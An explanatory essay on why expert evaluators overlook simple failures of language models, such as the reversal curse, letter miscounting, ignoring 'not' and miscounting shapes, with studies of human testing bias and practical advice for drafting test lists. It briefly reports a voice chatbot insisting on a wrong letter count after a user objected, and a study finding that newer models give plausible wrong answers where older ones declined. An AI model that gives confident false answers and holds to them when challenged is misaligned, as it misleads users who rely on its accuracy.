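# Why simple failures of AI models go unnoticed by expert evaluators, and how to find them

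## What counts as a simple failure, and how long known ones lasted

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that were also trained to answer questions and follow instructions, and they accept pictures as well as text. The best models do work that few people can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) credits models with a gold-medal result at the world finals of collegiate programming and a machine-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Yet models from several companies give the wrong number when shown a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many have no steam rising from them.

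Some mistakes of this kind lasted for years before an evaluator reported them. An evaluator is a person or team whose job is to test a model and report what it can and cannot do. Evaluators may work for the company that built the model, a university or a government institute.

### From a prompt to a score

A prompt is the text or picture that a user gives a model. Separate software first cuts the text into tokens, chunks of characters that often occur together, and replaces each one with a number, so the model does not receive the text letter by letter. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which reaches the model as "str", "raw" and "berry". The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a right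 answer one time and a wrong one the next. Each sampled answer is called a run. Many recent models can also write out working before they answer, which developers call reasoning. The user or the product's settings determine how much of it they do.

A model can use a fact it learned in training, which is somehow stored in its weights, or one it can read directly in the prompt. Developers can also add facts later by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a small set of chosen texts.

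An evaluator first chooses what to test, such as arithmetic or chart reading, then writes or borrows a set of prompts. A fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers is called a benchmark. The evaluator also decides which version of the model to test, how much reasoning to allow, whether the model may use a calculator or run code, and how many times to run each prompt. An answer key, a rule, a human judge or another model then determines whether each output is wrong. Software testers call this the oracle. Finally, the evaluator averages the verdicts and reports a percentage. The evaluator can miss a failure at any of these steps, most simply because nobody wrote a prompt that would trigger it.

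A failure case is a single input on which the model gives a wrong output. A failure mode is a set of many such cases that share a cause. For example, a model's claim that "strawberry" has two r's is a case of the failure mode of miscounting letters.

### Three tests for a simple failure

A simple failure is a model's wrong output on a task that an untrained person can state and solve in about a minute, and that the model's other results suggest it would get right. Kelly and colleagues used very similar criteria to pick the questions for their benchmark.

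The first two tests ensure that the failure is easy to check. Anyone can confirm that a model has miscounted some eggs, whereas confirming an error in a long proof takes a specialist. Because the failure must also be surprising, what counts as a simple failure depends on the model and the time. Failing to plan a journey is surprising in a model that can write working software, but it was not in a small model from 2018, which nobody expected to manage it.

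One borderline case that counts as a simple failure is a model recommending walking when a user asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The answer overlooks that the car has to be there too. Go programs that beat professionals have lost to a ring-shaped encirclement that a decent amateur would have seen coming. This falls just outside the definition because spotting the encirclement takes some knowledge of Go.

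Trick questions are harder to classify. When people are asked where the authorities should bury the survivors of a plane crash on a border, many start weighing the two countries. Because the wording misleads people too, a model that makes this mistake has not failed simply. Altered riddles, however, can expose simple failures. In one old puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. If the wolf and the cabbage are removed and the question is how the farmer gets the goat across, a person who has never heard the puzzle says that they row over together. A model that gives the textbook sequence of seven crossings has failed simply, because it was misled by its familiarity with the original.

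Some tasks that look elementary are hard for people. Few can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads in a minute. Listing the capital letters in a sentence is less obviously hard, but three of the four people Kelly and colleagues asked to do it left a letter out or added one. It is therefore sensible to try a task on a few people before calling a model's error on it simple. Kelly and colleagues kept a question in their benchmark only if at least three people in four had solved its original version.

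This definition is narrower than the one academic work tends to use. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, the first broad survey of that work, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) count as a failure any response that departs markedly from logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness, however hard the task. They sort failures by the kind of reasoning involved (intuitive judgement, formal logic and mathematics, or dealing with the physical world) and by their nature. Fundamental failures come from how developers build and train models, so they appear across many tasks. Limitations belong to one domain, such as physics problems. Robustness problems occur when a harmless rewording changes the answer. Simple failures occur in all three groups, but the fundamental ones are especially useful to search for because a failure found in one model probably exists in related models.

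### Four meanings of "unnoticed"

To say that a failure went unnoticed can mean at least four things, and they call for different remedies.

Some simple failures last because nobody notices them. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could not repeat certain odd strings that researchers now call glitch tokens, and more than two years passed before anyone described the problem in public. Finding such failures takes more searching or a different search method.

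Sometimes users noticed a failure that evaluators had missed. On September 13, 2026, a content creator known as Husk posted a clip in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen", spelled the word correctly, and still counted three. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee replied that the voice product ran on an older model, which could pass hard questions to a stronger one but had not done so here. Husk asked why a user's objection did not trigger the hand-over, and the employee conceded the point. In this case, users knew about the failure, but there was no route for that knowledge to reach the people who test the model.

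Evaluators may also know about a failure but think it unimportant. This situation is the hardest to document, because people seldom publish what they think isn't worth publishing, so the evidence is indirect. *A Basic Benchmark for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an outsider's test based on letter counting, argues that such errors should not be dismissed as quirks. That argument makes sense only if its author had met, or expected to meet, people who dismissed them.

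Finally, developers may leave a failure in place after researchers publish it. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don’t Know What Stuff Isn’t* follows one failure over four years. In 2019 Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze in Munich tested BERT, a language model that Google had released the previous October, and found that it behaved as if the word "not" were absent. Allyson Ettinger, a linguist then at the University of Chicago, found the same problem that year. In her tests, BERT completed "A robin is not a" with "robin" and "bird". In 2023 chatbots still made the error, though less often. When asked which animals have wings but don't have paws or lay eggs, Google's Bard replied that there were none, and ChatGPT correctly named bats but wrongly added flying squirrels. Better ways of finding failures would have changed little here, since the papers were already public.

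A failure can move between these states. For example, it may go unnoticed at first, then become widely known but remain unfixed.

### Six dated cases

The table below dates six simple failures, starting from the release of the earliest system known to have had each one, so the true gaps may be longer. The reversal curse, described in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), is a model's failure to recall a fact in the opposite order to the one in which it learned it. The row on shapes covers tasks such as counting closed regions or tangled loops in a drawing. The row on eggs comes from a report on Chinese state radio, 李 (2026), *“AI画不对13个鸡蛋”冲上热搜 大模型还需要补哪些短板*, whose title begins "AI can't draw 13 eggs".

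| Failure | Earliest system | First public report | Gap | How people found it | Earlier sighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring "not" | BERT, October 2018 | 2019 | About a year | Sceptical researchers tried fill-in-the-blank sentences | Some older text-analysis programs discarded "not" along with other function words |
| Repeating glitch tokens | GPT-3, 2020 | Early 2023 | Over two years | Researchers came across odd entries while grouping a model's tokens by similarity | Not known |
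| Recalling a fact in reverse | GPT-3, 2020 | September 2023 | About three years | By-product of work on another paper | Experiments in editing stored facts, where the edits worked in one direction only |
| Counting letters in a word | GPT-4, March 2023, and probably older models | 2024 for "strawberry" | A year or more | People typed in the question | Very likely among users, but undated |
| Counting and comparing shapes in pictures | GPT-4 with image input, 2023 | 2024 | A year or less | Researchers built visual tests for the purpose | Reports from 2023 of models missing what is odd in a picture |
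| Drawing exactly thirteen eggs | Image generators of 2022 | November 2026 | About four years | Members of the public tried it and shared the results | Industry tests of exact counts above ten |

The gaps are rough, and the last is the most debatable. Thirteen eggs became a talking point in November 2026, but Wang Jinqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the radio station that public industry tests had already found first-try accuracy of 30% to 50% on more than ten similar objects. Specialists therefore already knew the accuracy figures when the public came up with the egg example. The report also suggests that thirteen is difficult because egg boxes in the training pictures mostly hold twelve, sixteen or thirty, and because thirteen is prime and so cannot fill a neat rectangle.

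Models still had trouble with shapes after the failure was published. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models in mid-2026 on 85 visual problems of 17 kinds. The three people who took the same test averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds.

Only two of the six cases, negation and shapes, were found by people testing for that weakness. The other four were found by the public or as a by-product of other work.

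### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Berglund and colleagues found that training language models on the statement does not enable them to answer the question. Two members of the team, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, discovered the effect while working on an earlier paper about what models learn from their training data.

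The main experiment used facts about invented people, so the models could not have seen them before. The researchers had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They wrote 30 of these facts with the name first and another 30 with the description first. They wrote each fact in 30 wordings, because earlier work had shown that paraphrases help a model to generalise. A third group of 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of this text and asked it about the first two groups in phrasings that it had not seen.

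The result depended almost entirely on the order. Where training had put the description first, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when the prompt gave the description. When the prompt gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. Where training had put the name first, the figures were 50.0% in the same order and 0.0% in reverse. (The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.)

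A model might have learned something that didn't show up in its answers, so the researchers also compared probabilities. If any knowledge had carried over, a model given the description should assign a higher probability to the right name than to a random name from the training set. Across four sizes of GPT-3, each fine-tuned three times, none of the statistical tests detected a difference between the two probabilities. Other training settings, Meta's Llama models and a data set ten times larger did not help either.

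In a second experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a correct parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for the child. GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It named the child for only 33% of the pairs, even though the researchers asked each question ten times and counted one correct answer as a success. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the pairs included only those GPT-4 could answer in the first direction, its training text is secret, and its developer may have trained it to avoid giving information about private individuals. To address the last concern, the researchers tested Llama models without any such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

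The third experiment trained Llama models on instructions instead of facts. The instructions took the form of either "answer this question with that answer" or "answer with that answer when you see this question", and the models were then given only the question. Accuracy was above 80% when the instruction had put the question first and below 7% when it had put the answer first.

Models easily infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", so the weakness lies in how training stores facts. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" makes a model better at predicting B after A, but doesn't reward it for being able to produce A from B later. People have a mild version of this problem, since they are slower to recite the alphabet backwards, but the researchers knew of no human effect as stark as a drop to zero.

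The reversal curse counts as a simple failure in the invented version, because a person who is told that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can say who directed it within seconds. The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer would not qualify by itself, since most people have never heard of her. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always give a valid inference. A fair test therefore uses only the relation that follows from the original, as "child of" follows from "parent of".

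The first of the four meanings of "unnoticed" fits this failure best, because as far as the record shows, nobody had seen it. Kevin Meng and colleagues had found a hint of it when they developed a way to edit single facts inside a model and their edits did not carry over to the reverse direction. But they were studying how models store facts, and did not draw the broader conclusion that a chatbot cannot reverse a fact it has learned. Three groups reported the failure at about the same time in 2023, which suggests that it was easy to see once anyone looked. A team under Roger Grosse found it while measuring how much individual training texts influence a model's output, and Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published it independently a few days after Berglund and colleagues. Ordinary use would rarely have revealed it, because the facts people most often ask about appear on the web in both orders.

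Later work looked for ways to fix the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared models with different training objectives and found that GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. BERT, which also learns by filling in blanks, avoids the problem too, according to studies that Song and colleagues survey. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in the other order. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names kept intact, and the models became much better at reversal.

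The underlying asymmetry persisted in 2026. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on one direction alone leaves the part of the weights that would answer the reverse question at zero. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that had been trained successfully to answer reversed questions. The evidence suggested that these models store a fact as two separate entries, one per direction, with little sign of a single entry that works in both. A current chatbot will thus answer a reversed question if its training included the fact in that order, or if the fact is in the prompt. Ordinary next-token training has not removed the problem for obscure facts seen in only one order.

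### Counting letters

For a good part of 2024, chatbots asked how many r's are in "strawberry" usually answered two instead of three. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) takes this example from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had drawn attention to it that year, and extends it to 500 words and four kinds of question, including how many characters a word has and how many of them are distinct. Both commercial and freely available models struggled. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) found that GPT-4 made consistent errors on words of three to ten letters even when it worked step by step.

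The standard explanation for miscounting the r's in "strawberry" is tokenization. A model that receives "str", "raw" and "berry" as three numbers doesn't receive the individual letters, so to count correctly it must have learned how many r's each chunk contains. An old workaround supports this explanation. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that ChatGPT answered correctly if the user first had it list the letters one by one and then asked for the count in the list.

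But tokens cannot fully explain why models miscount letters. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) tested a range of models on a large number of words and found that they could usually recognise which letters a word contains. The frequency of the word or its tokens had no significant effect on errors. The number of letters occurring more than once was the best predictor of an error, and most models could not handle words in which a letter appears more than twice. This suggests that counting itself is a source of error. Both explanations can be true, since hidden letters make the task harder and counting repeated items is a separate difficulty. How much each one matters depends on whether a model that received single letters would still miscount, and the listing trick suggests that for short words it mostly would not.

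Unlike the reversal curse, letter-counting errors were easy for anyone with a chatbot to stumble on. Users noticed them first, and the academic studies of late 2024 followed an example already in circulation. Some specialists probably dismissed the errors too, because they could already explain them by how models split text into tokens, and an error with a known cause is easy to set aside as uninteresting. The evidence for this is mostly complaints from people who disagreed. The failure persisted for a while after the example became famous. In early 2025, *AI systems still can't count*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, found that GPT-4o still confused the first and second letters of words, while o1, an early reasoning model, got them roughly right.

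Reasoning has since largely solved the problem in strong models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) asked six models five letter-counting questions, 100 times each. The models were right 80.3% of the time with reasoning off and 99.3% of the time with it turned up. The improvement came only on the invented words in the test, which matters because a developer can teach a model the answer for "strawberry" without teaching it to count. On one question, GPT-5.4 went from 0 correct out of 100 to 100 out of 100, while two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition.

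However, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that several small, freely available models counted letters with close to the 33% accuracy that guessing would give. Some answered "one" nearly every time. Together with the "seventeen" clip, this means that letter counting is now a failure of particular products and settings. An evaluator who tests the flagship model with reasoning on will report the problem as solved, while a customer talking to the fast voice version may still run into it.

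### What the table cannot contain

The table includes only failures that somebody eventually found. It omits any failure that has existed since 2020 and has still not been found, and any that disappeared, unnoticed, with a model that nobody uses any more. The gaps therefore measure how long discovered failures went unnoticed, which is a poor guide to how long failures go unnoticed in general.

Counting only the failures people have found can make the average gap look much shorter than it is. Suppose twenty simple failures entered the models of January 2020, people found ten of them after eighteen months on average, and the other ten remain unfound in January 2026. A table drawn up then would have ten rows and an average gap of eighteen months. The true average for all twenty would be at least three years and nine months, because the unfound ones have already lasted six years, and it would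 still be growing.

The sample is further skewed towards famous failures. People date, screenshot and soon write papers about a failure that makes a good joke, but not one that appears only in the tenth message of a dull conversation about invoices. Song and colleagues say that research usually starts with a simple, intuitive test that exposes a glaring error, and large systematic studies follow, so what the field studies depends heavily on which tests people happen to try. They concede that the literature, including their own survey, may over-represent some kinds of failure, and they name long interactive exchanges as a neglected area. They also call for permanent collections of failures that keep the old cases, add new ones and are tested on every new model. Such a collection would show when a known failure disappears or comes back, but not how many failures remain undiscovered.

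## Why an expert's own list of tests leaves out the easy ones

Evaluators often decide what to test by writing a list of tasks with a few prompts for each. One explanation for why simple failures went unreported for so long puts the blame on this list. It has three premises:

1. A list of tests written by hand covers only what its author thinks of.
2. Authors decide what is worth checking by what people find hard and by what the model has already got right.
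3. Models' failures do not follow human difficulty.

If these premises are true, experts' lists will tend to leave out easy tasks, including the ones a model fails. The premise about human difficulty is too strong, but a weaker version is true and is enough for the argument.

### How well people notice what is missing

Experts cannot write tests they have not thought of, but they may know that their lists are incomplete and allow for it, for example by asking a colleague for more ideas or by reporting good results with caution. The argument is convincing only if they underestimate how much they have left out.

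Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that divides a breakdown into its possible causes. Engineers use such trees to estimate how likely an accident is. The tree in the study grouped the reasons a car might fail to start under battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, with a last heading for all other problems (described in *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading. Some saw the full tree, while others saw one with three of the six named headings removed. The researchers warned both groups in the instructions that the named headings probably did not cover all possibilities.

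Students who noticed the gap should have moved the share of the missing headings to "other". The researchers used the answers of the 93 students who saw the full tree to calculate how large "other" should have become. They later repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen of the mechanics saw the full tree.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Headings cut out | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been | Part of the missing share moved to "other" |
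|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but their figures show a larger difference. On the same tree, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and the students 16%. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and laymen, also found that people with more knowledge were more accurate, though they still did not adjust fully. Expertise therefore helps, but the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

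In another of the fault-tree studies, people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. An evaluator might similarly think a model is more reliable because the list of ways it might fail is short.

Psychologists disagree about why people adjust so little. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which heading a cause belongs under (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). If people can't think of the missing causes, a tester needs prompts from outside. If they trust the author too much, a colleague will help more by writing a list from scratch than by reviewing a finished one.

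In some ways, mechanics are better placed than AI evaluators to notice what a list leaves out. A car has a known set of parts, and an experienced mechanic has seen most of them break. A language model has no such set of parts, and evaluators may have had a new model for only a few weeks. But the mechanics were judging someone else's diagram, and people may be more suspicious of a list they wrote themselves in an afternoon.

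### Tests that can only agree with the tester

People also tend to choose tests that fit what they already believe. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They proposed other sets of three, and he told them whether each one fitted. Many guessed a rule such as "numbers increasing by two", tried sets like 6, 8, 10, heard "yes" every time and became confident. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 2, 4, 7 would have shown that the guess was too narrow, but participants seldom proposed a set they expected to get a "no".

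Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, disagree with the common view that the participants' behaviour shows a general bias towards confirmation. They describe it as a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where one expects to find the property in question, and they show that it is often a good strategy. It failed in Wason's task because every set that fitted the guess also fitted the true rule, so no positive test could get a "no". If the guess is too broad, only a positive test can reveal the error. For example, if the true rule is "consecutive even numbers" and the guess is still "increasing by two", then 1, 3, 5 fits the guess but gets a "no".

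Whether positive testing hides simple failures depends on what the evaluator believes. An evaluator may believe that a model can do anything an untrained person can do in a minute. That belief is too broad, and the evaluator can find simple failures by testing it on some one-minute tasks. But an evaluator who is looking for weaknesses is more likely to start from a belief about where the model fails, such as "it struggles with long proofs and specialist exams". This belief is too narrow, as in Wason's task. Hard questions keep producing failures that seem to support it, so easy questions look like a waste of time.

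A small change to Wason's task suggests a remedy. In a 1980 version that Klayman and Ha discuss, the experimenters labeled each set of numbers DAX or MED instead of answering "yes" or "no". The underlying rule was the same: increasing numbers were DAX and everything else was MED. Participants deliberately tested against their guesses even less than usual, yet they solved the task much more often, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of both.

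Professional habits do not remove this tendency. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) ran two experiments in which people with varying levels of expertise mostly tested the functions explicitly described in the specification, the document stating what the program should do. More expertise and more complete specifications only partly reduced this bias. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) found the same bias in every condition, and in some cases errors in the program made it worse. When testers thought aloud, most of their ideas about what to check came from the specification.

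A language model has no specification in this sense. The nearest substitute is probably the developer's announcement of what the new model does well, along with the benchmarks other evaluators already use. Both mostly cover impressive abilities. Developers don't announce that a model can tell which of two mugs is empty, so an evaluator who works from the announcement won't be reminded to test this.

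### Experts who looked straight at a gorilla

In a well-known 2013 experiment on expert attention, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked directly at it.

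Drew and colleagues also tested 25 people with no medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla, so the result does not show that expertise makes people blind to the obvious. Robson and Tangen (2023) provide better evidence for that idea in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. They hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. But they interpret this as a sign of skill, because analysts have learned to filter out whatever does not help them match prints.

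The people in these experiments also didn't have to decide what to test. The experimenters gave them a task, and they missed something else in the picture. So the experiments are more relevant to how evaluators read a model's answers than to how they write a list of tests. An evaluator checking the code in a long answer for security flaws may not notice that the model has miscounted the files. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that found five papers on the effect in radiology, adds that noticing one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others. An evaluator who finds one error in an answer might therefore do well to reread the answer for others.

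### Inferring easy successes from hard ones

When a person solves a calculus problem, we can reasonably assume they can also add. People seem to reason about language models in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief that the model will get another question right.

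Researchers used a survey to measure how people revise their beliefs about a language model after seeing one of its answers. Each participant first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen to be difficult for models. Most random pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, since a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence that a model can do arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

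BERT learned to predict when people's beliefs would change. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, it could tell which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggested that people react more strongly to errors, with an average predicted chance of a revised belief of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, seeing a model answer a basic question about colour correctly would hardly affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but seeing it get the colour question wrong would. People apparently assume that a model that fails an easy question can't answer harder ones. By the same logic, once a model has answered hard questions correctly, testing it on easy ones seems unnecessary.

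This can make a more capable model worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. If a user sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem, concludes that it can do mathematics, and sends it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get only two thirds of them right. A user who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic will use it only for that, and it will get every question right.

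To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared BERT's predictions of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *b* be the person's belief, between 0 and 1, that it will. The score for one question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

so a right answer earns credit for confidence and a wrong answer earns credit for doubt. The number α sets how much the wrong answers count. An α of 1 corresponds to a person who uses the model whenever they are at least 50% confident in it, and an α of 99 to one who insists on 99%. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1.

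With the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a small model, had the worst, at 0.466. With the 99% threshold, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, at 0.392 to 0.379. Vafa and colleagues attribute this to the false confidence a strong model creates. People see more right answers from it, and each one raises their expectations for other questions, including those it will get wrong.

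The reversal is weak evidence because it rests on a difference of about 0.01, estimated from 500 pairs of questions. A firmer result follows from the formula. When α is 99, the score nearly equals people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. That average was below 0.4 for all eight models, weak and strong, so people would on average have been about 60% confident in wrong answers.

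Some of the examples are close to simple failures. After people saw the largest Llama-2 model correctly answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy, they became more confident that it could say which of two narrators had done something clearly wrong. One had stuck a knife in a man's heart, and the other had taken games away from a son who skipped school. The model got this wrong. It also correctly tracked which positions some football players had swapped, but then failed on an almost identical question.

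The best objection to using this survey here is that the participants were members of the public who judged unnamed models after seeing a single answer. Professional evaluators know that models are uneven, and their job is to find faults, so they may generalize more cautiously. Vafa and colleagues also point out that people differ and that their expectations may change as they get used to models. There is only indirect evidence that evaluators reason as the survey participants did. Only two of the six dated failures described earlier were found by people testing for that particular weakness. This would be expected if most evaluators thought the others not worth checking, but it also fits several other explanations.

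### Easy for people is not the same as safe

The claim that models' failures do not follow what people find difficult owes much to a 2024 Nature study by Lexin Zhou and colleagues. They tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They graded the questions by how hard people would expect them to be, using measures such as the number of carries in an addition or letters in an anagram.

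Their results contradict the strong version of the claim. Models generally did better on questions that people would find easier, but even the largest and most heavily trained models were not reliably free of mistakes at any level of difficulty. The newer models had improved mostly on harder questions. They also tended to give a plausible wrong answer when they could not answer a question, whereas older models had often avoided it.

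Suppose a model fails 20% of hard questions and 2% of easy ones. An evaluator who wants to find as many failures as possible in a day will test the hard ones. But if users ask fifty easy questions for every hard one, the fifty easy questions will produce one failure on average and the hard question 0.2, so five out of six failures users see will be on easy questions. Testing hard questions can therefore be a sensible way to find failures quickly and still miss most of the failures that users see.

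Zhou and colleagues tested models that did not yet write out long reasoning before answering, so we can infer little from their figures about the best models of 2026. More recent results are mixed. The progress on letter counting suggests that reasoning has removed many simple errors in text, but models remain far behind people on simple visual problems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do worse on the questions people found easier. But they set out to collect questions that are easy for people and hard for models, so their results show that such questions still exist but not how common they are among easy questions in general.

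### Other reasons an easy test might be missing

Instead of overlooking the easy tests or thinking them unnecessary, evaluators may have known about the failures and not cared. This fits letter counting fairly well, since specialists already had an explanation for the errors, but it does not fit the reversal curse. Researchers published the reversal curse as a discovery, which they would have had little reason to do if it had been common knowledge.

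Ignoring a known failure can also be a reasonable decision. Testing time is limited, and a failure that users will rarely encounter may not be worth the time. In *‘Good’ Organisational Reasons for ‘Bad’ Software Testing*, Martin, Rooksby and colleagues observed testers at a small software company and concluded that the organisation has to define rigorous testing and proper coverage for itself. A test that looks careless to an outsider may make sense given what the company has promised its customers. The same could be true at an AI company. But unless somebody records the decision to ignore a failure, other people can't tell it from an oversight.

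A second rival explanation is that easy tests rarely bring an evaluator credit. A benchmark is useful for comparing models only if they score differently on it, so one that every model passes attracts little interest. If an evaluator tries fifty easy tasks and the model passes them all, there is probably no paper to write. A test that does reveal a simple failure can attract a lot of attention, as the reversal curse and "strawberry" did. Searching for simple failures therefore offers a small chance of a large reward, and a person whose career depends on steady publications may prefer a harder benchmark. This explanation seems plausible, but it is an inference from how research works, and nobody has measured how large the effect is.

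An expert's list may also lack easy tests because researchers stopped using them once systems passed. In 2015 Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook published twenty toy tasks for question-answering systems, known as bAbI, which included counting objects and understanding simple negation. Within about two years, systems trained on these tasks could pass all twenty, and researchers moved on to harder ones. Yet BERT, which came later, ignored "not". It was a different system with different training, so the earlier systems' success on the negation test was not evidence that BERT would understand negation. BIG-Bench Hard, published in 2022, similarly kept only tasks from a larger collection on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. This made the benchmark more informative about progress, but an evaluator who used it alone would not notice if a new model failed at something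 older ones could do.

Each of these explanations may fit different failures. Lack of imagination best explains the glitch tokens, because most people would not think to ask a model to repeat a meaningless string. Indifference better explains the failures at letter counting. The retirement of old tests may have helped hide the failures with negation, although researchers reported that problem fairly quickly.

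A simple experiment would help show whether evaluators leave out easy tests because they don't know that models fail them or because they don't care. Before testing a new model, evaluators could write down how well they expect it to do on a set of easy tasks. If they correctly predict the failures, they knew about them and chose not to test them. If they wrongly predict near-perfect scores, they did not know about the failures.

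### Checking a draft list

Telling evaluators about this is unlikely to be enough. In *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017) reviewed 65 articles on how biases affect software work. They report that warning people about a bias, describing it to them or giving them brief feedback rarely works, while longer training can be very expensive. They favour changing the task so that the bias has less effect, as in Planning Poker, which software developers use to estimate how long a job will take. Each developer picks a number privately and they all reveal their numbers together, so nobody's guess can influence the others.

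Two or more evaluators can each write a list of tests alone, then compare lists to find tests that some of them left out. This is better than passing round a single draft, because the fault-tree studies suggest that a reviewer will overlook much of what a draft omits. Tools can also supply ideas, and user studies of two such tools, CheckList and Weaver, suggest that testers find more with this kind of help.

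To illustrate the remaining checks, suppose an evaluator is testing a model that will process a company's invoices, and has drafted forty prompts about tax rules, currency conversion, contract terms and signs of fraud.

The evaluator can note where each prompt came from. If nearly all came from the developer's announcement or existing benchmarks, the list has the same weakness as the tests Teasley and colleagues observed. Emails from the people who currently process invoices would be a better source for the next ten prompts.

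Next, the evaluator can write out the small steps each hard task depends on and test them separately. For example, a question about late-payment penalties depends on knowing which of two dates comes first, and one about missing paperwork depends on finding the invoices without an order number. An untrained person could do either step in a minute, and neither would be on the original list. This is worth doing even when the model passes the hard question, because that success is what makes people stop checking the easier ones.

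The evaluator can also write one rule for where the model should succeed and another for where it should fail, and look for examples of both, as participants did with DAX and MED. For the invoice model, the first rule might be "it can read any clearly printed invoice" and the second "it makes mistakes when the tax rules of two countries conflict". Testing the first rule properly requires some very simple questions, such as how many invoices are on the page.

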